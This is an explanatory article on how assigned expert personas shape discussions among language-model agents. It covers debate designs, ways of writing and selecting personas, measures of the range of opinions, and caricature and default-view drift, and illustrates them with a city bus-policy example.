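# Expert Personas in Multi-Agent Deliberation: How Assigned Perspectives Shape a Discussion Between Language Models

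## What a panel of expert personas is

A panel of expert personas is a discussion among language models, each instructed to speak as a different kind of expert. People use such panels when they want several views of a question and expect a single chatbot answer to give only one.

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and picking one. Much of what it writes depends on the system prompt, a text that a developer or user places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. An agent is one running instance of a model, with its own system prompt and its own view of the conversation. Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, defines agents in nearly the same way, as "prompted instances of an LLM [large language model] that discuss a task".

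A panel of three agents can be one model run three times under three system prompts. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate between agents and found 151 distinct designs, 81.5% of which used a single underlying model for all the agents. When all the agents share a model, they differ at the outset only in their persona text and in the randomness in how the model picks words.

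### The bus panel

Suppose a city council wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses with self-driving electric buses by 2030. Its staff set up three agents and give each a persona, which is the description the agent speaks as:

- **Technologist:** "You are a transport technologist who asks whether the vehicles and their software will work reliably on this city's streets by the deadline."
- **Sustainability analyst:** "You are a sustainability analyst who compares the emissions of each option, including those from making the batteries and generating the power."
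- **Ethicist:** "You are an ethicist who asks who carries the risks of a change and whether those people had a say in it."

The technologist should raise technical readiness, the analyst total emissions, and the ethicist the drivers' jobs and the safety of pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with the new buses. None of the three personas specifies whether its agent should support the plan. Some researchers use personas this short. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) describes each role in a climate policy debate in one clause, such as "a retiree who thinks about energy bills on a fixed income". The next section covers the effects of longer descriptions.

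### From first answers to a result

In the first round, each of the council's three agents receives its persona and the question, and answers without seeing the others' answers. From the second round on, a program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for a new reply. The "discussion" consists only of this exchange of text, and an agent has no other information about its peers.

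Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the procedure into a formula. If $x$ is the question and $y_{j,t-1}$ is what agent $j$ wrote in the previous round, then agent $i$ next writes

$$y_{i,t} = D\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in N(i)\}\big),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose text agent $i$ receives, itself included, and $D$ is one round of debate. On a persona panel, $D$ also contains the persona text and so differs from agent to agent. With zero rounds of debate, the formula leaves only the independent first answers, and the designer can put those straight to a vote.

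Designers can change most of this. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared agents that speak in turn, each reading whoever spoke before, with agents that all write at once. It also tested adding an agent that summarizes each round. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) is a software library that lets the user decide which agents read which others, and how each agent should combine what it reads with its own view.

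In practice, designs vary much less than they could. According to Motger and colleagues, every agent reads all the others' messages in 72.2% of designs, and 86.1% pass messages on word for word. The agents decide the outcome jointly in 52.3% of designs, and a separate judge, usually another agent that reads the debate, decides it in 39.1%. Of the 97 designs with a formal rule for reaching the result, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% continue until all agents agree. The reviewers think that researchers adopted the usual interaction pattern by convention and seldom compared it with anything else. Most of the studies dealt with mathematics, logic or general knowledge, where an answer is right or wrong. In the bus example, the council would learn very little from a two-to-one vote, whereas a written summary could at least include the reasons.

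### Role, reasons and stance

Agents on a panel can differ in their role label, the reasons they give, and their stance for or against the proposal. The label does not necessarily determine the reasons or the stance, as the answers below, invented for the bus example, illustrate. Stances run from -1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the panel includes a second technologist for comparison.

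| Agent | Main reason | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Technologist A | Self-driving buses can already handle fixed routes, and reliability there will decide the matter | +0.67 |
| Technologist B | Reliability will decide the matter, and the buses cannot yet cope with snow | -0.67 |
| Sustainability analyst | The local grid burns so much coal that the new fleet would save little by 2030 | -0.67 |
| Ethicist | Drivers lose their jobs and pedestrians bear a risk that nobody asked them about | -0.67 |

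The analyst and the ethicist vote the same way for unrelated reasons. A contract for wind power would meet the analyst's objection but not the ethicist's, so a council that saw only the votes would not know what to change in the plan. The two technologists share a label and a criterion but take opposite sides because they judge the evidence differently.

Political scientists who study citizens' assemblies similarly distinguish considerations, the reasons and values that bear on a question, from preferences, the policies a person favours. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) applies their method to groups of agents. Participants rate a list of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and separately rank a few policy options. They can turn out to disagree sharply over policy while sharing an understanding of what the disagreement is about, as the two technologists do, or to agree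 on a policy without any shared reasoning behind it, as the analyst and the ethicist do.

Some researchers assign each agent's stance. Fadel and colleagues define agent $i$'s persona as a triple $\pi_i = (r_i, d_i, x_i^0)$: a role, a disposition (firm or open to persuasion) and a starting stance. They balanced the starting stances around neutral, so that neither side began ahead, and gave every role both firm and open agents. Because role and stance are separate inputs, the role does not have to determine the stance. Motger and colleagues likewise split persona attributes into background, personality and stance. Assigning stances guarantees disagreement at the start, but they point out that it may also impose a conflict that the question would not have produced. The bus panel assigns no stances, so any disagreement among its agents has to come from the model.

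### Range and balance of views

The range of views is how many different positions and reasons a discussion contains, and how far apart they lie. For stances alone there is a simple measure, the variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})^2,$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s stance and $\bar{x}$ is the group's average. It is 0 when all agents hold one stance and at most 1 on this scale. For the original panel of three, with Technologist A in the technologist's seat, it comes to about 0.40. Now suppose the ethicist drops the point about drivers and pedestrians and repeats the analyst's point about coal. The variance is still 0.40, although the discussion has lost a whole line of argument. Flechtner uses a measure that would register the loss. It treats each participant's answers on all considerations and preferences as a list of numbers and averages the distance between every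 pair of lists.

Balance of views is how evenly the assigned perspectives share the discussion and its final summary, which is separate from their range. For example, the technologist might write four long paragraphs on sensors while the others write one short paragraph each, and the summary might then have five sentences on software and end with "ethical concerns were also raised". Every perspective is present, so the range may be wide, but the balance is poor. Three agents that make the same point at equal length would have perfect balance and almost no range. Becker found that agents with longer contributions could dominate a discussion and move its decision toward their own view, particularly when the task was to write a summary.

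### Where the practice comes from

Organisations used structured panels long before language models existed. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts revise theirs over further rounds. The devil's advocate is older. The Catholic Church appointed an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood, whatever the official privately thought. An agent assigned an opposing stance has much the same role.

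Both parts of the idea were developed for language models in 2023. One was role-play prompting. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's score on a set of algebra problems rose from 53.5% to 63.8% when it was told that it was "an excellent math teacher". Later results are much more mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert personas improved tone and format but lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested expert roles on 20 models. One model gained 44 percentage points on algebra over the usual instruction to think step by step, while another dropped from 73% to 40% on a test of commonsense reasoning. An expert label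 therefore doesn't reliably make a model more accurate, but a panel needs the label for a different purpose, to change which concerns the agent raises.

The other half was multi-agent debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. Three agents debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single agent. Choi and colleagues later tested such methods on seven benchmarks and found that discussion added little, because a majority vote over the agents' first answers accounted for most of the improvement. Their benchmarks mostly have correct answers, so the result does not carry over directly to a question like the one about buses. Du and colleagues also designed their procedure to bring the agents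 to a common answer, so a panel meant to keep three perspectives apart uses it for the opposite purpose.

Chan and colleagues combined the two in the same year. Their agents judged the quality of chatbot answers, each under a different persona; *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) lists the roles in a three-agent version as General Public, Critic and Scientist. Accuracy with ChatGPT rose from 53.8% for one agent to 60.0% for a pair, and the benefit largely disappeared when both agents had the same role description. The test had only 80 questions, so the gain was about five more correct judgements, which is weak support for the claim that different personas are essential.

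Distinct personas have since become common. Motger and colleagues found them in 53.6% of the 151 designs, but that count includes agents that differ only in stance, such as an "angel" and a "devil", so it is not the share of expert panels. Designers wrote the personas by hand in 28.5% of designs and had a model generate them to suit the task in 17.9%. The remaining designs, coincidentally also 53.6%, specified no persona. This means that only 46.4% of designs specified any persona, which does not quite fit with 53.6% having distinct ones. Perhaps the reviewers counted some opposing debate roles as distinct personas even where the prompt described no character. Given this discrepancy, the share of designs with distinct personas can only be put at about half.

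### Why different perspectives might help a group

The best-known argument comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, whose *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) holds that the quality of a group's decisions depends more on its cognitive diversity than on its members' individual ability. Landemore (2013) uses "cognitive diversity" to mean differences in how people see and interpret the world. She builds on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled problem-solving as a search in which each solver improves a solution until stuck, and then someone who looks at the problem differently continues. Very able people who all think alike get stuck in the same place.

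Hong and Page's theorem does not support using the panel for a plain yes-or-no decision on the buses. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. The theorem requires that no solver reach the best option from every starting point, and that for every inferior option, some solver can improve on it. With two options, the first requirement means that every solver who starts at the worse option stays there, while the second means that at least one does not. A panel that looks for a better plan, such as electric buses with drivers first and automation later, is closer to what Hong and Page had in mind. But the theorem also assumes that all solvers rank solutions the same way, and an ethicist and a technologist may well rank them differently.

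Landemore was also writing about people, who differ in experience and training. Organisers of citizens' assemblies get that variety by drawing members at random from the population. Three agents running on one model share the same training and differ only in a sentence or two of persona. Flechtner therefore treats diversity as something to measure in a group of agents before the discussion begins.

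## How expert personas are written and how much range they add

Designers base a persona on their own understanding of the debate, a model's description of it, or a record of what real people said.

### Where the content comes from

The council's staff in the bus example wrote their three personas by hand. Motger and colleagues point out that this gives the designer precise control, but only works if the designer knows beforehand which perspectives matter. In one design they review, agents play historical philosophers at a symposium. Another detects phishing websites using agents that each inspect one thing, such as the web address or the page's code. The three personas in the bus example don't mention how a passenger in a wheelchair would board without a driver's help, so the agents may well never raise it.

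Designers can also have a model choose the personas. *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for discussions between agents, includes a prompt for generating one participant at a time, with a role and a description of their expertise or needs, "complementing the existing participants to foster a rich discussion". According to *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), the generator receives the earlier personas each time to prevent duplicates. Generating personas this way saves work and fits the panel to the question. But if the same model chooses the participants and then plays them, it can leave out a participant who would raise a concern it tends to overlook, and then fail to raise that concern when playing the others.

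Transcripts give personas a firmer basis. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) built personas from recordings of an appeals court, a school board and a district council. They took each speaker's 25 longest speeches, had a model note the goals, policy positions, values and style in each, and then had it condense the notes into a short profile. Prompts built around these profiles imitated the speakers rather poorly, even with sample utterances added. A classifier trained to recognise each real speaker accepted 26% to 38% of the agents' turns as genuine, depending on the model and set-up. After further training on the transcripts, the figure was 51% to 61%. Weak imitation is probably acceptable for a council of agents that needs a sustainability analyst's concerns rather than a copy of one particular analyst.

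Interviews allow questions about the exact issue under discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an agent interview a person about a policy and then speak for that person among other agents. While developing the system, they used simulated people instead. A model turned randomly drawn characteristics, such as age and occupation, into life stories, because bare lists of characteristics tend to produce biased and similar answers. Even with life stories, the agents in 1,000 discussions of an open-ended policy agreed at the earliest point the procedure allowed. The researchers then switched to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority means less for another. The range of views on a panel evidently depends on the question as well as the personas.

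### From survey answers to a persona

Flechtner tested a method that starts from what citizens actually think. The raw material was the answers that members of three citizens' assemblies gave before they deliberated: 29 people on energy policy in Australia, 41 on the replacement of a bridge in Fremantle, and 56 on Swiss health care. Each had rated a list of considerations. The procedure then ran as follows:

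1. Rescale every rating so that it expresses how far a citizen lies above or below the assembly's average on that consideration.
2. Sort the citizens into five groups per topic with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups whose members lie close to their own group's average. It starts from 30 random positions, and the tightest result counts.
3. For each group and each consideration $j$, compute $\Delta_j = \bar{z}_j^{\text{group}} - \bar{z}_j^{\text{topic}}$, the gap between the group's average rating and everyone's. Keep the five considerations with the largest gaps in either direction, and mark each as high or low.
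4. Give these five to a model, which writes a profile of six to eight sentences. The profile must explain the group's priorities, the trade-offs it would accept and what it fears could go wrong. It may not contain a name, age, occupation, place or any other demographic detail.
5. Show only the profile to a second model, the validator. From the full list of considerations, it picks the five that such a person would care about most and marks each as high or low.
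6. Accept the profile if at least three of the five picks match the original ones and at least three of those matches have the right direction. Otherwise, identify what the validator missed, choose a new strategy, such as an explicit contrast with other views or a worked scenario, and rewrite.

One group of ten people in the energy assembly rated nuclear power as mature and its risks as trivial compared with those of emissions. According to their profile, Australia already mines uranium and should use it at home, and their main worry is "not the technology itself but political timidity".

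All 15 profiles passed, after an average of about six attempts each. First drafts must often have failed, even though they came from capable models and presumably read well. The threshold is low, since a profile can pass with two of its five priorities unrecognisable, but it is not trivial. A validator picking at random from the list of 30 considerations would accept only about three profiles in 1,000. The loop checks only the persona text, so a separate check is needed to see whether the agent raises these priorities in the discussion.

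The method greatly widened the range of views at the start of the discussion. Flechtner's distance measure, which compares the agents' questionnaire answers, rose from about 7.5 without personas to 27.7 with them. The human figure is about 18.8, though that is an average over twelve assemblies and the pilot covered three. The personas probably overshot the human figure because each profile includes what makes a group unusual and omits what it shares with everyone else. The agents also had instructions to hold their viewpoint consistently. These wide starting differences did not lead to human-like deliberation, as a later section discusses.

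Two details of the design are reasons for caution. First, each group of citizens got one of the five seats regardless of size. The energy groups had 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 members, so one agent represented a single citizen. Second, Flechtner grouped the citizens by their considerations alone, so that the agents would have to derive policy preferences from reasons. But the model that wrote the profiles was instructed to include the policies each perspective would support or oppose. Those policies are the model's guesses, and they partly determine the preferences the agents were supposed to derive themselves.

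### Yao's experiment

Flechtner compared using personas with using none, which leaves open how much detail a persona needs. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) varied the amount of detail separately from the way the agents interact. Developers usually upgrade both at once, so they cannot tell which one widened the range.

The experiment used 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, selected because they allow several reasonable positions. Examples include what is wrong with capitalism and why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Seven models from seven companies answered them in spring 2026: DeepSeek, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.4-mini ran in only some of the conditions because of cost.

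There were five levels of detail, from no persona at all to a life story, all describing the same 20 fictional Americans. They answered in one of three formats:

- **Separate answers:** each of the 20 personas answers once, without seeing anyone else's text.
- **Interview:** each persona answers and then twice receives the question "What else do you think about this topic?", again without seeing the others.
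- **Group discussion:** five personas, chosen to differ demographically, talk for three rounds and read everything said so far. The instructions do not ask them to agree or to disagree.

Yao also tried four simple changes to the setup with separate answers and no personas. The first added an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. The second raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, from 0.7 to 1.0. The third added a statement that respondents vary in age, race, income and so on, and the fourth added five short personality descriptions such as "analytical, cautious".

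### Counting opinions in free text

A three-round discussion is hard to compare directly with a single paragraph because the discussion contains many remarks like "I agree with your point". About 40% of the group-discussion replies contained such phrases, compared with 1.5% of the separate answers. Yao therefore had a model extract the opinions from every reply before comparing them, counting as an opinion any self-contained statement that someone could agree or disagree with. The model left out plain facts, practical instructions, self-descriptions and empty hedges such as "it's complex". Yao checked 398 extracted opinions by hand and judged 98.2% of them correct. A different extraction model often split individual replies differently but ranked the conditions almost identically.

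Another model then turns each opinion into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Opinions with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two opinions is the dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$ of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical meaning and near 0 for unrelated statements. Three measures use these similarities.

**Mean pairwise distance** is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of the $N$ opinions:

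$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - x_i \cdot x_j\right).$$

**Cluster count** is the number of distinct opinion categories. An algorithm starts with each opinion in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until the average similarity between any two groups is below 0.65.

**The Vendi Score** estimates the effective number of different opinions without a fixed cut-off. It takes the table of all similarities, divides it by $N$ and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 and can be read roughly as the shares of independent themes. The score is

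$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

It equals 1 if all opinions are identical and $N$ if they are entirely unrelated.

Here is how the measures behave for three opinions about the buses, with invented similarities:

| Three opinions | Mean pairwise distance | Cluster count | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point about coal power three times (all similarities 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
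| Two versions of the coal point (similarity 0.8) and one opinion about drivers' jobs (0.2 to each) | 0.60 | 2 | 2.30 |
| Coal, drivers' jobs and snow (all similarities 0.2) | 0.80 | 3 | 2.89 |

The cluster count treats the two coal statements as one opinion, while the Vendi Score rises slightly because they differ. Mean pairwise distance measures how far apart opinions are but not how many kinds there are, so a discussion split between two distant positions can score as high as one with a dozen.

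The cluster count and the Vendi Score also rise with the number of opinions, and a model without a persona produces more of them, averaging 338 per question compared with 204 under the most detailed personas. Yao corrected for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of equal size from each condition. In these samples, a one-sentence persona raises DeepSeek's number of categories from 60 to 80. Without the correction, it appears to lower the number from 114 to 107.

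### One sentence does most of the work

The table gives the mean pairwise distance for separate answers, averaged over the seven models.

| Level | System prompt | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.599 |
| Role | "You are an elementary school teacher. Respond from that perspective." | 0.659 |
| Basic | Name, age, race, gender, occupation and city | 0.652 |
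| Mid | The same plus education, income, marital status, religion and politics, about 60 words in all | 0.655 |
| Pro | The same plus a life story of about 150 words | 0.672 |

Naming only the occupation produced about four fifths of the total gain in range. It widened the range on all seven models, and on six of them it had a larger effect than all later additions combined. On Llama, the two effects were about equal.

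Adding demographic details to the occupation increased the range on DeepSeek and Llama but reduced it on Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini. On GPT-5.4-mini, the distance was 0.577 without a persona, 0.610 with an occupation and 0.580 with demographic details added, so the details removed nearly all of the occupation's benefit. In group discussions, the format closest to an expert panel, the distance was lower with demographic details than with the occupation alone on five of the six models tested. Yao suspects that an occupation evokes a wide range of associations, which demographic labels narrow to stereotypes, a problem the next section examines.

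In the published prompts, the Role level ends with "Respond from that perspective" and the Basic level does not. The comparison therefore changes both the persona and the instruction, so some of the shorter persona's advantage could come from the explicit instruction to use it.

Yao also had 27 annotators compare pairs of answers to the same question without knowing which persona had produced each one. They found the Role answer broader in 38.1% of judgements and the Basic answer broader in 28.6%, which fits the measurements but is not statistically significant. They also found Role broader than Pro more often than the reverse (44.0% to 27.4%), again not significantly, although the measured distance is slightly larger for Pro on most models. Yao had told them not to count biographical colour as a new viewpoint, so perhaps such colour accounts for some of the extra distance under the life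 stories. However, the annotators judged the breadth of single answers, and a panel's range depends on the differences between answers.

The occupation added 0.064 to the mean pairwise distance, roughly 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler methods, personality descriptions, which added about 0.025 on the same six models. The instruction to consider diverse perspectives added less than 0.01, and the higher temperature and the list of demographic dimensions added almost nothing. At the higher temperature, a model expresses the same opinion in somewhat different words.

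Yao advises adding more personas before making them richer. When Yao split the 20 Pro personas into random groups of five, between 59% and 82% of the opinion categories in one group had no close match in another, depending on the model. Rewriting the same 20 people from Basic to Pro left 45% to 72% of categories unmatched on the same six models. Some of these mismatches are noise, since two random halves of the answers without personas differ in about 30% of their categories, and smaller groups are more likely to have unmatched categories. New personas and richer ones scored about the same on a version of the Vendi Score that measures how much two sets of opinions add to each other. The evidence doesn't clearly show that more personas add more range than richer ones, but a one-line persona takes far less work to write than a biography, so the advice still seems right.

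### The gain shrinks in a group discussion

Personas increased the mean pairwise distance by a similar amount in all three formats, between 11.5% and 13.6% from None to Pro. The number of opinion categories behaved quite differently. Yao reports the increase for the Pro personas, and averaging the per-model counts in the same way gives the increase for the Role personas:

| Format | Occupation only (Role) | Full life story (Pro) |
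|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | +42% | +46% |
| Interview | +83% | +82% |
| Group discussion | +19% | +15% |

Each persona has three turns to develop its own angle in an interview, but Yao found that agents in discussions drifted towards a shared account. When asked about assertive women in interviews, different personas talked about insecurity, power in relationships, and girls whose classmates call them bossy. In discussions, they settled on a common story about upbringing, the media and the value of exposure.

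But the discussions had only five personas, while the other two formats had 20, and correcting for the number of opinions does not remove that difference. A sample of opinions from 20 personas will tend to contain more categories than an equally large sample from five. Some of the drop from 46% to 15% may therefore come from having fewer personas rather than from the discussion itself. It does seem clear that a 200-word biography gave the discussing agents no advantage over a single sentence.

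Discussion can also produce more range than asking agents separately. With the same five Pro personas, mean pairwise distance was higher when they discussed as a group. Interviews and discussions also produced different material. About 79% of the categories in one had no close match in the other, against a noise level of 29%. An organiser who wants as many considerations as possible should run both and merge the results.

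### How far the results reach

Yao measured coverage, meaning which opinions appear at all. A panel can cover every view in a city and still give a position held by 2% of residents as much space as one held by 60%. Off-topic or implausible opinions could even raise the scores, because they lie far from the others.

The discussion prompts were neutral, so the main results do not show what an organised debate would do. Yao ran one follow-up test, on a newer DeepSeek model with five fixed personas, that changed the instructions after the first round. Asking the personas to seek agreement lowered the mean pairwise distance from 0.723 to 0.690. Asking them to bring out disagreements raised the number of opinions per question from 72 to 120 but left the distance nearly unchanged at 0.716. Asking for points not yet made lowered the distance to 0.680. Rebuttals mostly stay on the subject of the point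 they rebut, which may be why they add opinions without adding range. The test covered only one model and one short protocol, and it did not include designs that assign opposing roles.

The personas were also ordinary Americans with occupations, not specialists, and the questions were broad. Yao warns that the effects may differ in size for narrower policy questions, which have fewer reasonable positions. The bus question is one of these narrower questions.

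### Choosing personas as a set

A persona adds range only if it differs from the others on the panel. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, therefore selected personas as a set. They embedded a large pool of persona descriptions, much as Yao embedded opinions, and compared two selection methods. The coverage method picks personas so that nearly every persona in the pool is similar to one of those picked. The dispersion method picks the set whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible. They also had a model evolve new personas over many generations and kept those that were far from the existing ones.

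In one of their tasks, a model lists unusual uses for an everyday object such as a tin can. Personas drawn at random raised the diversity of ideas by only 8.7% over no persona, while the bred ones raised it by 78.8% but made the ideas 5.1% less useful. Across all the sets they tried, distance among personas was positively but loosely correlated with distance among ideas. The correlation on this task was 0.40, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

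The dispersion method produced the widest set of personas, but by the researchers' criterion they resembled only 0.5% of the original pool, compared with 90.1% for the coverage method's personas. A council should choose typical personas to find out what residents think, and distant ones to find objections that nobody has thought of.

Personas can each be unusual and still resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that varied personas made product ideas more diverse, but that making the personas more eccentric did not steadily increase diversity. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a random selection of ordinary people produced more diverse ideas than a hand-picked group of creative fitness entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs may each have been inventive, but they all came from the same narrow field. All of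 this work concerns creative ideas, so it applies to policy arguments only by analogy.

### A weak and a strong sustainability persona

The council's staff could expand the sustainability analyst's persona in two ways.

- **Weak:** "You are Laura Bennett, a 38-year-old sustainability expert from Denver. You studied environmental science, cycle to work and care deeply about the planet. Give the sustainability perspective."
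- **Strong:** "You are a sustainability analyst. Respond from that perspective. Compare total emissions up to 2040, including battery production and the power stations that charge the buses. Cuts in the next five years count for more with you than larger cuts promised for later. You would accept human drivers for longer if that brought electric buses sooner. You worry that scrapping diesel buses with years of use left wastes the emissions from building them. Support or oppose the plan as the figures for this city suggest."

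The weak version consists of biographical details unrelated to buses. It also implies a verdict, since someone who cares deeply about the planet will presumably favour anything electric, and it gives the agent no reason to consider the coal burned to power the local grid.

The strong version opens with the occupation, which Yao found mattered most. It then states priorities, an acceptable trade-off and a worry, following Flechtner's instructions to the writing model. Unlike those instructions, it leaves the verdict open, so the analyst can still oppose the plan. The evidence for adding these sentences is indirect. Yao's longer personas mostly added facts about who someone is, and none of these experiments compared them with personas that add the same number of words about what an expert weighs.

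Staff can test each persona before they use it. They write roughly 20 statements about the plan, mark the five the analyst should care about most, and ask a second model to pick five after reading only the persona. Given the weak version, the model would probably pick general statements about the environment and miss the one about battery production. Staff should repeat the test for the technologist and the ethicist and compare the three selections. If fairness to future generations appears in both the analyst's and the ethicist's selections, staff should remove it from one of those personas.

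If the staff have time left over, they would do better to add a fourth and fifth persona than to write about Laura Bennett's childhood. An adviser on disabled passengers would be a good choice, because it would add the question of who lowers the wheelchair ramp.

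## Stereotyped experts and the model's own default view

A persona description can seem convincing and still produce a poor expert once the agent starts talking. The usual failures are caricature, flattening and default pull, and each would look different in the bus debate.

Caricature reduces an expert to a few predictable traits. Suppose the technologist points out that the depot can charge only half the new fleet overnight. A caricatured ethicist replies, "Before we discuss chargers, we must ask whether this transition is fair." That reply would fit almost any debate. An ethicist could more usefully ask whose buses the city would cancel until the depot can charge the whole fleet.

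Flattening removes the differences among people who share a label. If the council ran the panel with three different ethicist personas, all three might write, "We must balance innovation with the rights of affected workers through inclusive dialogue." Real ethicists disagree more deeply. One might accept the lost jobs if the new buses killed fewer pedestrians. Another might hold that no number of lives saved entitles a city to test vehicles on people who never agreed to it.

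Default pull is the drift of every persona towards the view the model gives without one. The technologist might write, "The software can't yet cope with snow, but clean, automated transport is the right direction." The analyst and the ethicist then each add a worry of their own and reach the same verdict.

An agent playing an ethicist may mention fairness in every sentence and still end with the model's usual opinion, so a vivid persona is not evidence of an independent view.

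### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed one of the first measures of caricature in text. They count a text as a caricature if a reader could tell it apart from a default answer and if it also exaggerates the persona at the expense of the topic. Applied to the ethicist, their method would run like this:

1. Have the model write 100 comments for each of three prompts: an ethicist on the bus plan, a "person" on the bus plan, and an ethicist with no topic at all.
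2. Turn the comments into embeddings and train a classifier to tell the ethicist's bus comments from the person's. Test it on the fifth of the comments held back from training. If its accuracy is near 50%, the persona has made no detectable difference, so there is no caricature to measure.
3. Find the words that distinguish the ethicist's topic-free comments from the person's bus comments. One list might contain "fairness" and "dignity", the other "depot" and "timetable".
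4. Average the embeddings for each list and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result, $V$, is a direction that runs from talk about buses to talk typical of an ethicist.
5. Measure how far the ethicist's bus comments lie along that direction.

The score for the last step is

$$E = \frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}{\cos(S_p, V) - \cos(S_t, V)},$$

where $S_{p,t}$ stands for the ethicist's comments on buses, $S_t$ for the person's comments on buses and $S_p$ for the ethicist's comments without a topic. Each cosine is an average similarity to $V$. If the three averages were 0.3, -0.3 and 0.5, the score would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The ethicist's bus comments would then lie three quarters of the way from ordinary comments about buses to generic ethicist talk.

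Cheng and colleagues ran the method on GPT-4 with 15 personas, including the neutral "person" and others defined by ethnicity, gender, age or politics. The classifier distinguished every persona from the default with better-than-chance accuracy. In simulated interviews, its accuracy was above 95% for all of them, so only the exaggeration score was informative there. In simulated forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores.

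Broad topics such as "health" also produced more caricature than specific ones, and caricature scores fell as the researchers narrowed the health topic over five levels. A council should therefore get a less caricatured ethicist by asking about the 2030 deadline or the depot than by asking about the future of transport.

A low caricature score does not rule out stereotypes. The simulated women's answers scored low, even though one woman, given no topic, wrote an enthusiastic comment about her new vacuum cleaner. An ethicist persona that does its job well will also score above zero, because words about risk and consent are typical of ethicists. The score is more useful for comparing two drafts of a persona than as something to minimise.

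### Statements that push agents to extremes

Some sentences in a persona cause more exaggeration than others. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) tested which ones mattered by removing sentences from political personas built from a large American election survey. The personas described the agent as loving any party or group that the survey respondent rated 90 or more out of 100, and hating any rated 10 or less.

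Before the agents interacted, they overstated the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by 15 points. Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap down to the survey's level. The agents still attributed almost every good trait to their own party and almost every bad one to the other, until the researchers also removed the sentence naming the agent's party.

These exaggerations carried over to a simulated social network of 500 agents. With full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party. Removing both kinds of statement from the private personas made cross-party ties much more common, but editing only the public biographies that other agents see had little effect. No version of the personas matched the human data on every measure, so the experiment doesn't show how to write a realistic persona.

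Michailidis and colleagues suspect that salience is the cause. A survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, while each sentence in a persona works as a standing instruction. The political divide stayed just as wide when the researchers also told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, so extra biography didn't dilute the political sentences. The weak sustainability persona's line about caring deeply for the planet is a similar statement of feeling, and adding a hobby would probably not weaken its effect.

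### Fidelity and variety in *The Chameleon's Limit*

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chameleon's Limit* that making agents follow their personas more closely, which might seem to cure flattening, has a drawback. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, occupation, politics and personality, and discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory. Eight models then played the remaining 1,144 personas. Each persona took a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times.

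For the personality test, the researchers compared the personas with 2,058 Americans. They treated each set of answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions and measured the cloud of points in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one persona nearby. "Nearby" means within the distance to that person's $k$-th closest human neighbour.
- **Uniformity** compares the distance from random locations to the nearest persona with the distance from one persona to the next. A value of 0.5 means a random scatter, and values near 1 mean tight clusters.
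- **Complexity** estimates how many independent ways there are in which neighbouring personas differ.

They also measured fidelity, the rank correlation between the trait level they assigned (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on the test. The trait gap in the last column is the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas, divided by the spread within each group.

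| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
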